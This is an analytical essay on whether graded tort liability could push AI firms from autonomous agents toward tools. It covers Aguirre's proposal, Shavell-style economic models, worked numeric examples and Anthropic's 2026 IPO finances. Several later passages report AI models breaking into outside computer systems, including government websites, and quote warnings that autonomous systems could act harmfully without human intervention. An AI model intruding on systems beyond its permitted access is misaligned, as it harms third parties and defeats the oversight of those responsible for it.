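# Can graded liability steer AI firms from autonomous agents toward tools?

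## The proposal to make autonomous AI more costly to build

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. In the United States and other common-law countries, the rules come mostly from tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Damages compensate the victim and give a firm that expects to pay them a reason to prevent the accident. Some lawyers and researchers have proposed applying that incentive to companies that develop artificial intelligence.

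Many liability proposals aim to make AI companies more careful, through better testing and stronger safeguards. Graded liability is more ambitious because it also aims to influence what kind of AI they build. The rules become stricter as a system becomes more autonomous, general and capable, so a firm can avoid the strictest rules by building something more limited. Anthony Aguirre published a detailed scheme of this kind in March 2025. He is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He expects the scheme to turn companies away from the most powerful autonomous systems and toward tools that people control.

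### Tools and agents

The distinction between a tool and an agent is older than today's AI products. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that was trying to work out how to build a safe superhuman machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that the nonprofit assumed such a machine would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as a counterexample.

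Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one to a person, who can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A self-driving car could use the same software to make the same calculation, but nobody would review the route before the car set off. According to Karnofsky, both kinds of program calculate which action scores highest on some measure, and they differ only in the next step: a tool reports the result, while an agent carries out the action. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a reference entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits him with the term.

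Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate a program's calculations from its actions, so software that could run as an agent could also run as a tool. He meant this as good news, but it also implies that a firm with an excellent tool has already done much of the work of building an agent. The agent is often the better product. For example, someone who needs to get to the airport would usually rather have a ride than directions. In response to the argument that people would choose agents to outrun their rivals, Karnofsky said this called for security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe ones. Graded liability is a financial version of such measures.

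Today's agents mostly run on language models. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for agents, distinguishes a model that stops after giving one output to a prompt from an agent that breaks a goal into subgoals, chooses software such as a web search or a program that runs code, checks the intermediate results and continues over many steps. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), by 2026 a single high-level instruction to an ordinary commercial developer tool could start whole teams of sub-agents. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale that runs from a system able to do one automated task to a level-five system that performs all tasks without oversight, which no agent now in operation does. A law that charges more for autonomy has to draw a line on such a scale, and firms near the line will have good reason to dispute its position.

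### Who pays, and when

Under negligence, the ordinary rule in American tort law, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty of care already covers AI developers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. To win, the victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against such a malfunction. Courts would judge what was reasonable from precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs. A developer that had matched its competitors' best practice would have a fair chance of paying nothing, even if the losses were large.

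Strict liability removes that defense, so whoever caused the harm pays even if they were careful. One form of it applies to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. Gabriel Weil is a law professor and probably the most persistent advocate of using liability to govern AI. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples of harms covered by this form, rubble from someone blasting dynamite nearby and a bite from a neighbor's pet tiger. When courts decide whether an activity belongs on the list, they weigh how large its risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most advanced AI could conceivably qualify, but judges are reluctant to extend the list, and they usually decline to apply it to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. A strict liability rule for AI would therefore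 probably have to come from a legislature.

Joint and several liability deals with harms that more than one party helped cause. For example, one company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third run it for customers. Under this rule, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of the responsible companies, most likely the richest, and that company must then recover the others' shares itself.

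A safe harbor places a firm under a lighter liability rule if it meets a certain condition. The condition can be almost anything a legislature wants to encourage. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who obtain a certificate from a government-authorized private body should be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse. Most of the safe harbors in Aguirre's scheme instead depend on limits to the AI system itself.

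### Aguirre's scheme

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most acute risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he gives a rough test for each property. His examples date from early 2025.

| Property | A system is strong in it if it can... | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily gain that ability | self-driving cars, financial trading bots | GPT-4 (a 2023 language model), image classifiers |
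| Generality | handle a wide range of tasks, including ones outside its deliberate training, and learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero (a game-playing program) | AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | match human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model) | GPT-4, Siri |

For a system that combines all three, Aguirre would have legislation declare its creation and operation abnormally dangerous. The companies that create, provide or host the model would then face strict, joint and several liability for any harm it does, which means they would pay even if they were not at fault. This liability would not extend to end users. Executives and board members would also face personal liability, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases, but only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, so the scheme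 threatens them less than a quick reading suggests.

A system that lacks one of the properties would face only ordinary fault-based liability. Aguirre gives an example of each kind. A trustworthy but limited personal assistant is general and autonomous but weak. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and would stay under the considerable regulation it already faces, with no extra liability. The third example is a system that is highly capable and general but "passive", by which Aguirre means largely incapable of independent action.

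A developer could also qualify for an exemption by showing that its system is provably safe or that a risk analysis puts the expected harm at a negligible level, or by keeping the system small. Aguirre separately proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model, initially 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training, and the limit for the small-model exemption would be at least ten times lower. For most of these exemptions, the developer would write a safety case, a documented argument that the system stays within the stated limits, and an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve it. The exemption for small models requires only credible estimates of the computation, which makes it the easiest to claim. Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms could make limits on computation less relevant over time, and that would include the limit in this exemption.

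These ways to avoid the harshest rule cover more than Karnofsky's idea of a tool. The self-driving car qualifies even though it makes its own decisions on the road. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what to build instead, uses "Tool AI" for systems that stay under human control, including some that act by themselves within guaranteed bounds. (Aguirre adds that a tool can still be dangerous.) So a firm could go on selling agents if it kept them narrow or weak.

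The exception for passive systems, however, is narrower than it looks. To count as passive, a system must be very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement "even under modest modification". A strong general model that a customer could turn into an agent with a little extra software would fail that test. Such software is now a routine commercial product, so few of the most capable general models seem likely to pass.

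Aguirre would supplement damages with injunctions and, later, licensing. The legislation would specify when a judge could order a halt to training or running a system that endangers the public. Under his licensing tiers, a system strong in two of the three properties would have to be registered before training, and would need independent audits and an approved safety case before release. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Once these rules exist, developers would qualify for the safe harbor by complying with them, and weak, narrow or passive systems would get lighter regulation instead of lighter liability.

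The proposal puts liability first for speed. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. AI developers, by contrast, are already liable for harm they cause, so a legislature could clarify and raise that liability without first writing detailed technical standards. The Keep the Future Human website presents the whole plan in four parts: oversight of computation, caps on computation, enhanced liability, and tiered safety standards.

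### The prediction

Aguirre defines full AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. He thinks, and hopes, that under his proposed liability companies would probably "simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable, because their own leaders would be at risk. He includes the injunctions in case liability proves insufficient.

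Aguirre offers no estimate of how large the liability would be or how it would compare with the profits from such a system. He argues by analogy with American law, which already imposes strict liability for transporting very hazardous materials such as explosives, gasoline, poisons and radioactive waste. He reasons that heavier liability for the more dangerous option gives people a natural incentive to choose a safer one. The precedent shows that courts and legislatures can run a graded system, but it is much weaker evidence that companies would switch to the safer option. Carriers still truck gasoline under strict liability, and pay for the accidents, because people want the gasoline. AI companies might do the same if agents are valuable enough.

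Aguirre supplies two of the strongest reasons for doubt. In a footnote he writes that lawsuits will take years to decide and will probably end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies". He is describing ordinary fault-based liability, and he uses the point to argue for making executives personally liable. But strict liability would only spare plaintiffs from having to prove fault. They would still have to prove that the system caused the harm and how much they lost, and then wait for the appeals. Much of the delay would therefore remain, and a typical award might still be small relative to the revenue of a very large company. More broadly, he writes in Keep the Future Human that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for protecting the public from the large-scale dangers of a new technology, and that the job belongs to regulators. He sees liability as the measure that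 can take effect while the regulators get organized.

When Aguirre wrote, he could list full AGI as a theoretical category with no current examples, and the prediction was about companies declining to build something. But his liability rule applies below that level, to any system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. A commercial agent built on an expert-level general model plausibly meets all three tests already. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are putting agents to work. AI companies have also disclosed several incidents in which their models broke into outside computer systems, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A graded rule passed now would have to persuade firms to restrict or withdraw products that have paying customers,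 which is harder than persuading them not to build a future product.

### The wider argument over liability

Few people in this debate think AI companies should be free of responsibility for harm. *Acting with AI* notes that a 2025 California statute already bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense in itself. The disagreement is over how large a role liability should play. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would build the whole system around it and use other policies to fill the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues see it as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterward. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules, although legal experts doubt that it is strong enough. Some think stricter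 liability would mainly slow useful innovation. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, an argument that Weil (2025) summarizes and then disputes in *The Case for AI Liability*.

Aguirre's prediction requires three things. A harm that may be years away has to count as a cost in a company's plans today. That cost has to be higher for an agent than for the tool the company could build instead, by enough to outweigh what the agent would earn. And the company has to respond by moving researchers and computing power from agents to tools. It could respond more cheaply by leaving the planning software as capable as ever and having a person approve each action. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre worries about people whose role has shrunk to clicking "yes, go ahead", and his condition about modest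 modification would cover the crudest versions of this workaround. But a company could still withhold or restrict a product while continuing the research behind it, so it is unclear whether the incentive would change what companies research.

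## How a difference in liability would change what a firm builds

A firm choosing between an agent and a tool will compare what each would earn after paying for the harm it causes. The liability gap is the agent's expected liability minus the tool's. The firm builds the agent if the agent's extra profit before liability is larger than this gap, and otherwise builds the tool. Adding the same amount to both products' liability would reduce the firm's profit but would not change the choice between them.

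A product's expected liability for one year is:

L = p × min(H, A) × w × q × s ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the product causes the harm in a given year | 1% |
| H | size of the harm | $5 trillion |
| A | assets that a court could seize from the firm | more than H |
| w | weight the firm gives to rare events (1 if it treats a 1% chance as exactly 1%, less if it tends to ignore it) | 1 |
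| q | chance that the victims' claim succeeds | 1 |
| s | share of the damages that falls on the developer | 1 |
| r | yearly rate at which the firm discounts future payments | any |
| t | years between the harm and the payment | 0 |

The term min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm H and the firm's assets A, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. The ideal case sets each factor at the value most favorable to graded liability, and later sections examine the factors one by one.

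Suppose an agent would earn a firm $30 billion a year before liability, and a tool would earn it $12 billion. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) Even if the firm builds the agent with reasonable care, the agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $5 trillion of harm to outsiders. The tool carries no such risk. The agent's expected liability is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion a year, far more than the $18 billion of extra profit, so the firm builds the tool.

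The gap could shrink to 36% of its ideal size before the firm changed its mind. The factors that shrink it multiply, so if victims had a 60% chance of winning and the developer had to pay 60% of the damages, the gap would already be down to that 36%, or $18 billion.

A firm that could sell a tool instead is also easier to deter from building the agent, and the better the tool, the less liability is needed. An expected liability of $25 billion would leave the agent profitable, but the firm would still prefer the tool.

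### Care and activity level

The example works only under strict liability. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why by separating two decisions a driver makes: how safely to drive (care) and how many miles to drive (activity level). Under negligence, a driver who takes due care never pays for an accident, so the driver has no reason to consider the remaining danger to pedestrians and will go out even for trips of little value. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and so has reason to go out only when the trip is worth the risk it creates.

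Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the algebra. Someone engages in an activity z times and gets a total benefit of b(z). Each time, they spend x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best outcome for society maximizes

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

Under strict liability, the injurer bears all of these costs and so maximizes the same quantity. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard maximizes only b(z) − zx, which leaves out z × p(x)h, the harm that remains despite due care. The injurer still takes the right amount of care, because falling short would cost more than complying, but engages in the activity too often.

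Whether an AI firm builds an agent at all is mostly a question of activity level, which can be zero in Shavell's 1980 model. The 1% in the example is the risk that remains after reasonable care. Under negligence the firm pays nothing for that risk, so it earns more from the agent ($30 billion) than from the tool ($12 billion). Under strict liability it would lose $20 billion a year on the agent. Shavell shows that a high standard of care can partly make up for negligence's failure to control activity, so courts could discourage agents somewhat by requiring unusually expensive precautions. In the example, though, those precautions would have to cost more than $18 billion a year to change the firm's choice.

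The boundary between care and activity is less firm than this suggests. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, note that courts mainly use negligence to judge product designs, such as the position of the gas tank in the Ford Pinto. A court could in principle decide that making a system autonomous was a careless design when a tool would have done the job, and negligence would then affect a firm's choice between the two. But the court would have to weigh all the benefits of agents against all the harms they might cause, which is much harder than deciding where a gas tank should go.

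Negligence also comes to resemble strict liability when firms cannot be sure what standard a court will apply, as Craswell and Calfee showed in work that Daughety and Reinganum cite. If a careful developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a court will call it careless anyway, its expected liability for the agent is $10 billion, still less than the $18 billion needed.

According to Shavell (2018), American courts impose strict liability only if an activity is uncommon and remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care. He considers the requirement that it be uncommon a logical error with perverse results. That requirement would be especially awkward for AI agents, since each new customer makes them more common and adds to the total risk.

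The effect of liability also depends on who gets hurt. In the model that Daughety and Reinganum start from, customers know how risky a product is and pay less for a riskier one. A business that knows an agent sometimes deletes files, for example, will want a discount. The firm therefore bears the cost of harm to its customers whether or not they can sue, and strict liability only adds legal fees. Strangers cannot bargain for a discount, which is why the $5 trillion harm in the example falls on them. Liability also matters where customers misjudge the risk, as they may with a new technology.

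### From liability to research on autonomy

Shavell's models explain how much of an activity a firm will choose, but Aguirre's prediction is also about what firms will develop. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) comes close to modeling development directly. In its model, a monopolist sells robots that act alone in some situations and need a human operator in the rest. Research widens the range of situations in which the robots can act alone. The manufacturer is responsible for accidents in the autonomous mode, and the user for accidents under human control.

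In Langlais and Li's model, a manufacturer moved from negligence to strict liability sells fewer robots and spends less on research into autonomy. Each robot becomes more expensive to supply, so the firm has fewer sales from which to recover the cost of research. Its liability also grows with each additional situation in which the robot acts alone. Langlais and Li assume that the autonomous mode is safer, as may be true of cars, so the reduction in research can be harmful in their model. Aguirre would regard that reduction as the purpose of the rule.

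Their model also suggests a risk for Aguirre's proposal. Once the market is large, moving *users* from negligence to strict liability increases research on autonomy, because people who must pay for their own accidents will value a machine that takes over the task and makes the manufacturer liable. Something similar could happen with AI. A professional who acts on a tool's advice may be held responsible for the result, whereas Aguirre's strict liability for agents falls on developers and hosts and spares end users. Some customers might pay extra for an agent to avoid that responsibility, which would increase the profit that liability has to outweigh.

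*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a firm that could develop a self-driving car. The firm decides how much to invest in safety over time, when to launch and what to charge, and the law makes it pay some fraction of the damage from accidents. If safety research is cheap, the firm develops the car at any level of liability, and if it is very expensive, the firm never does. For costs in between, the firm invests nothing and never launches the car if liability is above a certain threshold. This result is the strongest theoretical support for Aguirre's prediction.

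Below the threshold, heavier liability makes the car safer in the long run, but it delays the launch and reduces sales, which weakens the firm's reason to invest in safety early on. When Dawid and Muehlheusser fit the model to the American car market, where they put the average damage at about $39,000 per vehicle, these early drawbacks outweigh the later benefit. A suitable negligence rule does better. I would not assume that ranking holds for a $5 trillion harm, but the threshold does not depend on the numbers for cars.

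The threshold depends on where the firm starts. Dawid and Muehlheusser mention in a footnote that liability heavy enough to stop a firm starting from nothing may not stop an established firm that has already built up enough knowledge about safety. The established firm has already paid for that knowledge and only needs to maintain it. AI companies are now in that position, so a rule that would have prevented agents if it had passed in 2020 might not be strong enough to remove them.

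Under the standard economic rule that Galasso and Luo (2024) describe in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a firm replaces a product when the new one's expected profits, after development and marketing costs, exceed the old one's profits. For a firm that already sells an agent, the tool is the new product and has to earn back its development costs. Liability encourages the switch by reducing the agent's profits. It can also delay the switch, because lawsuits use up money and attention, and because plaintiffs may present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. The redesign problem should be smaller under strict liability, where plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness.

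### Keeping the agent

The firm also has several ways to reduce its liability without giving up the agent, and the most welcome is to make the agent safer. Suppose safeguards costing $5 billion a year would cut the chance of the harm from 1% to 0.1%. Expected liability would fall to $5 billion, and the firm would keep $20 billion a year from the agent, which is more than it would keep from the tool.

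This is how strict liability is supposed to work, and Aguirre's exemption for systems with negligible expected harm follows the same logic. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, recommend strict liability when the injurer is the one who could adopt a safer technology, and negligence when the victim is. That favors strict liability for AI developers, since bystanders can do little to make an agent safer. The weak point is the firm's estimate of the risk. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance by watching an agent for a year, so a firm that wants to build the agent can easily believe the lower figure.

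Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni also argue that negligence standards should depend mainly on how safe the result is, not on how much the injurer spent. A developer that found a cheaper way to make a tool safe could then keep the savings. Graded liability leaves tools under negligence, so a standard based on spending would give their developers less reason to look for better methods.

The firm could also raise its prices. In Shavell's account of taxis, strict liability makes drivers add the expected cost of accidents to the fare, and people take fewer rides. The remaining rides are worth their full cost, including the risk to pedestrians. Graded liability could likewise raise the price of agents, with some customers paying it and others switching to tools. An economist might call this a success, but it would fall well short of what Aguirre wants.

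This holds only if the risk grows with sales. Shavell assumes that twice as much driving causes twice as many accidents. If a single copy of an agent could cause the full $5 trillion of harm, selling half as many copies might barely reduce the firm's expected liability. The liability would then act like a fixed cost, and a firm already charging the most profitable price could not recover it by charging more. To keep the agent more profitable than the tool, the firm in the example would need another $32 billion a year. It might get some of that if its rivals faced the same rule and raised their prices too, or left the market.

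Customers may also judge a product's safety by its price. In *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995), a firm first does safety research whose results buyers cannot see, and buyers then infer how safe the product is from the price the firm sets. So the effect of a price increase on sales depends partly on what customers infer from it.

A more worrying option is to stop selling the agent and use it inside the company. Suppose the agent would be worth $8 billion a year to the firm's own researchers, and running fewer copies under closer supervision would reduce the yearly chance of the harm to 0.1%. The firm could sell the tool for $12 billion, gain $8 billion from the agent, and carry $5 billion of expected liability. It would make $3 billion more than a firm that had only the tool. It would also continue its research on agents, even though all its public products would be tools.

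Aguirre's rule covers internal use, because it applies to training and operating a system as well as providing it to others. Existing law may even fit internal use better than sales, because judges usually decline to hold a maker strictly liable for a dangerous object it has sold. In practice, though, outsiders might never learn that an agent inside the company had caused the harm. A firm that expected to escape blame half the time would count only half the liability when making decisions.

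Suppliers could also put pressure on a firm, since Aguirre's rule applies to hosts as well as developers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) models a supplier that sells the same material to several industries and stops selling to one because the liability is too high. The supplier loses little if that industry was a small part of its business, but innovation there falls sharply. A cloud company might similarly refuse to run agents if it earned little from them, even if their developer was willing to take the risk, though it would have more reason to keep running them if it earned a lot.

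### Where to draw the line

A firm can also respond to a tier boundary by designing a product that falls just below it. The ordinary negligence rule already has a similar boundary. In Shavell's model, an injurer who falls slightly short of due care pays for the whole harm, while one who just meets the standard pays nothing. Injurers therefore take exactly as much care as the standard requires. This is fine if the court has set the standard correctly, and the same is true of a line between agents and tools.

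Suppose the firm can also build two products that fall between the tool and the autonomous agent. One is an agent with checkpoints, where a person reviews each important decision. It earns $22 billion a year and does an expected $5 billion of harm. The other is a click-through agent, where a person approves every step without really reading it. It earns $27 billion and does an expected $40 billion of harm. The table shows which of the four products leaves the firm with the most money under different rules. The last column shows the result if delay, failed claims and similar obstacles cut all liability to a fifth of its full amount.

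| Rule | Full liability | One-fifth of full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp line: strict liability for the full agent only | click-through agent ($27 billion) | click-through agent ($27 billion) |
| Sharp line: strict liability for the full and click-through agents | agent with checkpoints ($22 billion) | agent with checkpoints ($22 billion) |
| Smooth scale: the firm pays 20% of the harm for checkpoints, 60% for click-through and 100% for the full agent | agent with checkpoints ($21 billion) | click-through agent ($22.2 billion) |
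| Strict liability for every product | agent with checkpoints ($17 billion) | agent with checkpoints ($21 billion) |

If a sharp line is in the wrong place, the firm moves from the full agent to the click-through agent, and expected harm falls only from $50 billion to $40 billion. Under a smooth scale, strong liability keeps the click-through agent expensive, so the firm doesn't choose it. When liability is weak, the discount for slightly less autonomy is enough to make the click-through agent the best choice again. A well-placed sharp line gives no such discount, so it still works at weaker levels of liability, but the firm goes back to the full agent once liability drops below 16% of its full value.

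Strict liability for every product does as well as the best sharp line in both columns, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as an agent. Damages are already higher for more dangerous products. The case for grading therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as sparing makers of ordinary tools the legal costs of strict liability, or giving them an advantage that courts and voters can easily understand.

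Aguirre's scheme uses sharp lines, and his test for passive systems would probably put the click-through agent on the strict side. But he would have consortia of companies, working with nonprofits and government agencies, develop the standards that define terms such as "passive" and "narrow". The companies with the most to gain from a badly placed line would help to draw it. If the definitions stayed vague, the line would also blur. A firm that saw a 60% chance of a court classifying its product as an agent would expect to pay 60% of the full liability, just as it would for the click-through agent on the smooth scale.

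## What agents earn and what liability has cost AI firms so far

In the example, a firm earns an extra $18 billion a year by selling an agent instead of a tool, and liability has to outweigh that gain. While the leading AI developers were private companies, outsiders had little to compare the figure with. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its amendment a week later are unusually good evidence of what an AI company earns and which legal risks it considers important.

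### Revenue

Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. About $17 billion of the 2026 total came in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Sacra estimates that the annual rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on which expenses are counted. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which Anthropic blames mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, the company had a profit margin of 15%, or roughly $10 billion a year at that pace.

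OpenAI's figures are still estimates. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in July at about $100 billion a year. Sacra estimates Anthropic's revenue that month at $65 billion a year, which would leave around $35 billion for OpenAI if the two estimates are comparable.

The share of revenue that comes from agents matters most here and is the least certain number. Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay, with 79% coming from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions, but either kind of customer may be running an agent or just asking questions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to the investment firm Inter Capital. Particle News' *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 as It Eyes a Possible IPO* puts the company's total at roughly $14 billion at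 about that time, so Claude Code brought in a little under a fifth. That leaves out the agents that customers build for themselves on Claude, and total revenue has since grown more than fivefold. The share today could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

### Why customers pay for autonomy

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would lose to agents in the market. A tool needs a person to read and approve every suggestion, and that person costs money, slows the work down, and contributes less as the software improves. Branwen was replying to Karnofsky, who had suggested that people could get most of the benefit of AI from tools.

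Branwen also argued that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more effort will give better answers than one that can only use what it is given. If so, a company that builds only tools gives up some quality as well as some convenience, and liability has to outweigh a larger profit from building agents.

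Programming illustrates both points. A programmer using a tool copies the suggested code into a project, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the tool. Claude Code, an agent, reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and fixes what fails. The programmer saves time, and the code is better because the agent has already tested it.

Agents also bring in more revenue per customer because they can use far more tokens. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. At the prices Sacra lists for the model Opus 5.5 ($4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written), a question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000 costs less than three cents. If an agent instead spent an afternoon on a task for the same customer, reading 5 million tokens and writing 200,000, the bill would be $24 before discounts, more than 800 times as much. According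 to Sacra, spending can grow with the length and complexity of the tasks people delegate, even if the number of users does not.

The sales figures fit Branwen's argument, although better models would have increased revenue even without becoming more autonomous. But according to Sacra, Claude Code produces changes for a person to review. Many customers are therefore paying for the long stretch of work between reviews, and might accept a rule that kept a person involved in important decisions. They may be buying something close to the agent with checkpoints in the example.

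Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic warns human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. If so, reviews would either hold the agent back or become a formality, and customers would have a reason to pay for an agent that runs without human review.

### What AI firms have paid

Most of the money AI firms have paid so far over legal claims has little to do with autonomy. In 2025 Anthropic settled with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The website Penchan puts the settlement at about $1.5 billion and lists a separate suit by music publishers as undecided. More such payments may follow. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledges that courts have not yet resolved how copyright law applies to training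 a model.

None of this adds to the liability gap, because a model that only answered questions would have needed the same books, and its maker would have owed the authors the same amount. Copyright makes AI more expensive to develop without making agents more expensive relative to tools.

The same is mostly true of harm to people who talk with chatbots. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle lawsuits by families of teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves. They did not disclose the amounts. OpenAI has faced similar suits. The harm in these cases is terrible, but the software produced only words. A rule that penalized autonomy would leave such a product in the lighter tier, and a firm that gave up agents to focus on chatbots would still face all of this liability.

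Driver assistance is different, because the software controls the car. In 2019 a Tesla running the company's Autopilot system drove through an intersection in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Of that, $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensation and $200 million was punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

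A navigation program that only recommended a route could not have caused that crash by itself, so the verdict counts as part of the difference in liability between an agent and a tool. But Aguirre's scheme would add no liability here, because he treats a self-driving car as narrow and leaves it under the existing rules.

The 2026 break-ins by AI models are the incidents closest to what Aguirre has in mind. Roll Call reported that their targets included government websites. Anthropic disclosed a breach of its own in October. According to Eastland, the Trump administration's new AI task force responded by telling companies to report such incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not specify the consequences for companies that don't comply. Neither article reports that a developer has paid damages to a victim.

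| Type of claim | Amount | Compared with the firm's yearly revenue | Could a tool have caused the same harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | about $1.5 billion (Anthropic, 2025 settlement) | 33% of 2025 revenue, but 2% at the pace of late 2026 | Yes |
| Chatbot harm to users | undisclosed (Character.AI and Google, 2026 settlements) | unknown | Yes, for the most part |
| Driver-assistance crash | about $243 million (Tesla, 2025 verdict) | about 0.25% of 2024 revenue | No |
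| Intrusions by agents | no damages in Eastland's or Roll Call's reports | none | Not without a person to carry them out |

The table contains no payments for general-purpose agents. Growth can also quickly shrink a penalty relative to a company's revenue. Anthropic's settlement with authors equaled a third of its revenue in the year of the settlement, but a year later the company was earning that much in about eight days.

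The intrusions could still become expensive, though the law is unclear. Researcher Ben Hayum told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers must keep their models from helping to cause harm, or whether users share the blame for the instructions they give. At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Criminal law may be less useful, he said, because some hacking offenses require proof of intent.

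Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Hawley's proposal was therefore much weaker than Aguirre's strict liability, even though Hawley wants to hold companies responsible for rogue agents. In the same week, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding".

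### Legal risk in Anthropic's filing

In its filing, Anthropic warns investors at length about harms that have not yet cost it anything. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages on risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in the filing by the rocket company SpaceX. One of the risks is that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

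Several of the legal warnings concern agents. Franzen reports that Anthropic does not know when an agent's actions could legally bind the organization using it, or whether Anthropic's contractual limits on liability will hold up. Anthropic has accepted unlimited liability for certain third-party claims in some agreements with outside organizations that evaluate its models. It also warns that a severe enough incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from the company about consumer protection, privacy and product safety, but the demand does not establish wrongdoing.

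Reducing these risks might be expensive. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the settlement with the authors. Cutting those customers off would presumably reduce Anthropic's exposure to lawsuits over misuse, but it would lose their revenue, and so far the lawsuits have cost less.

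Companies that sell shares list every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later accuse them of hiding one, so the length of the risk section should not be read as a forecast. News coverage of the filing includes no estimate of what Anthropic expects to pay for harm by its agents.

The risk of liability doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, and its shares rose on the first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors may have thought heavy liability unlikely, or may have reasoned that they could lose no more than they paid for their shares.

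### How much liability would make agents unprofitable

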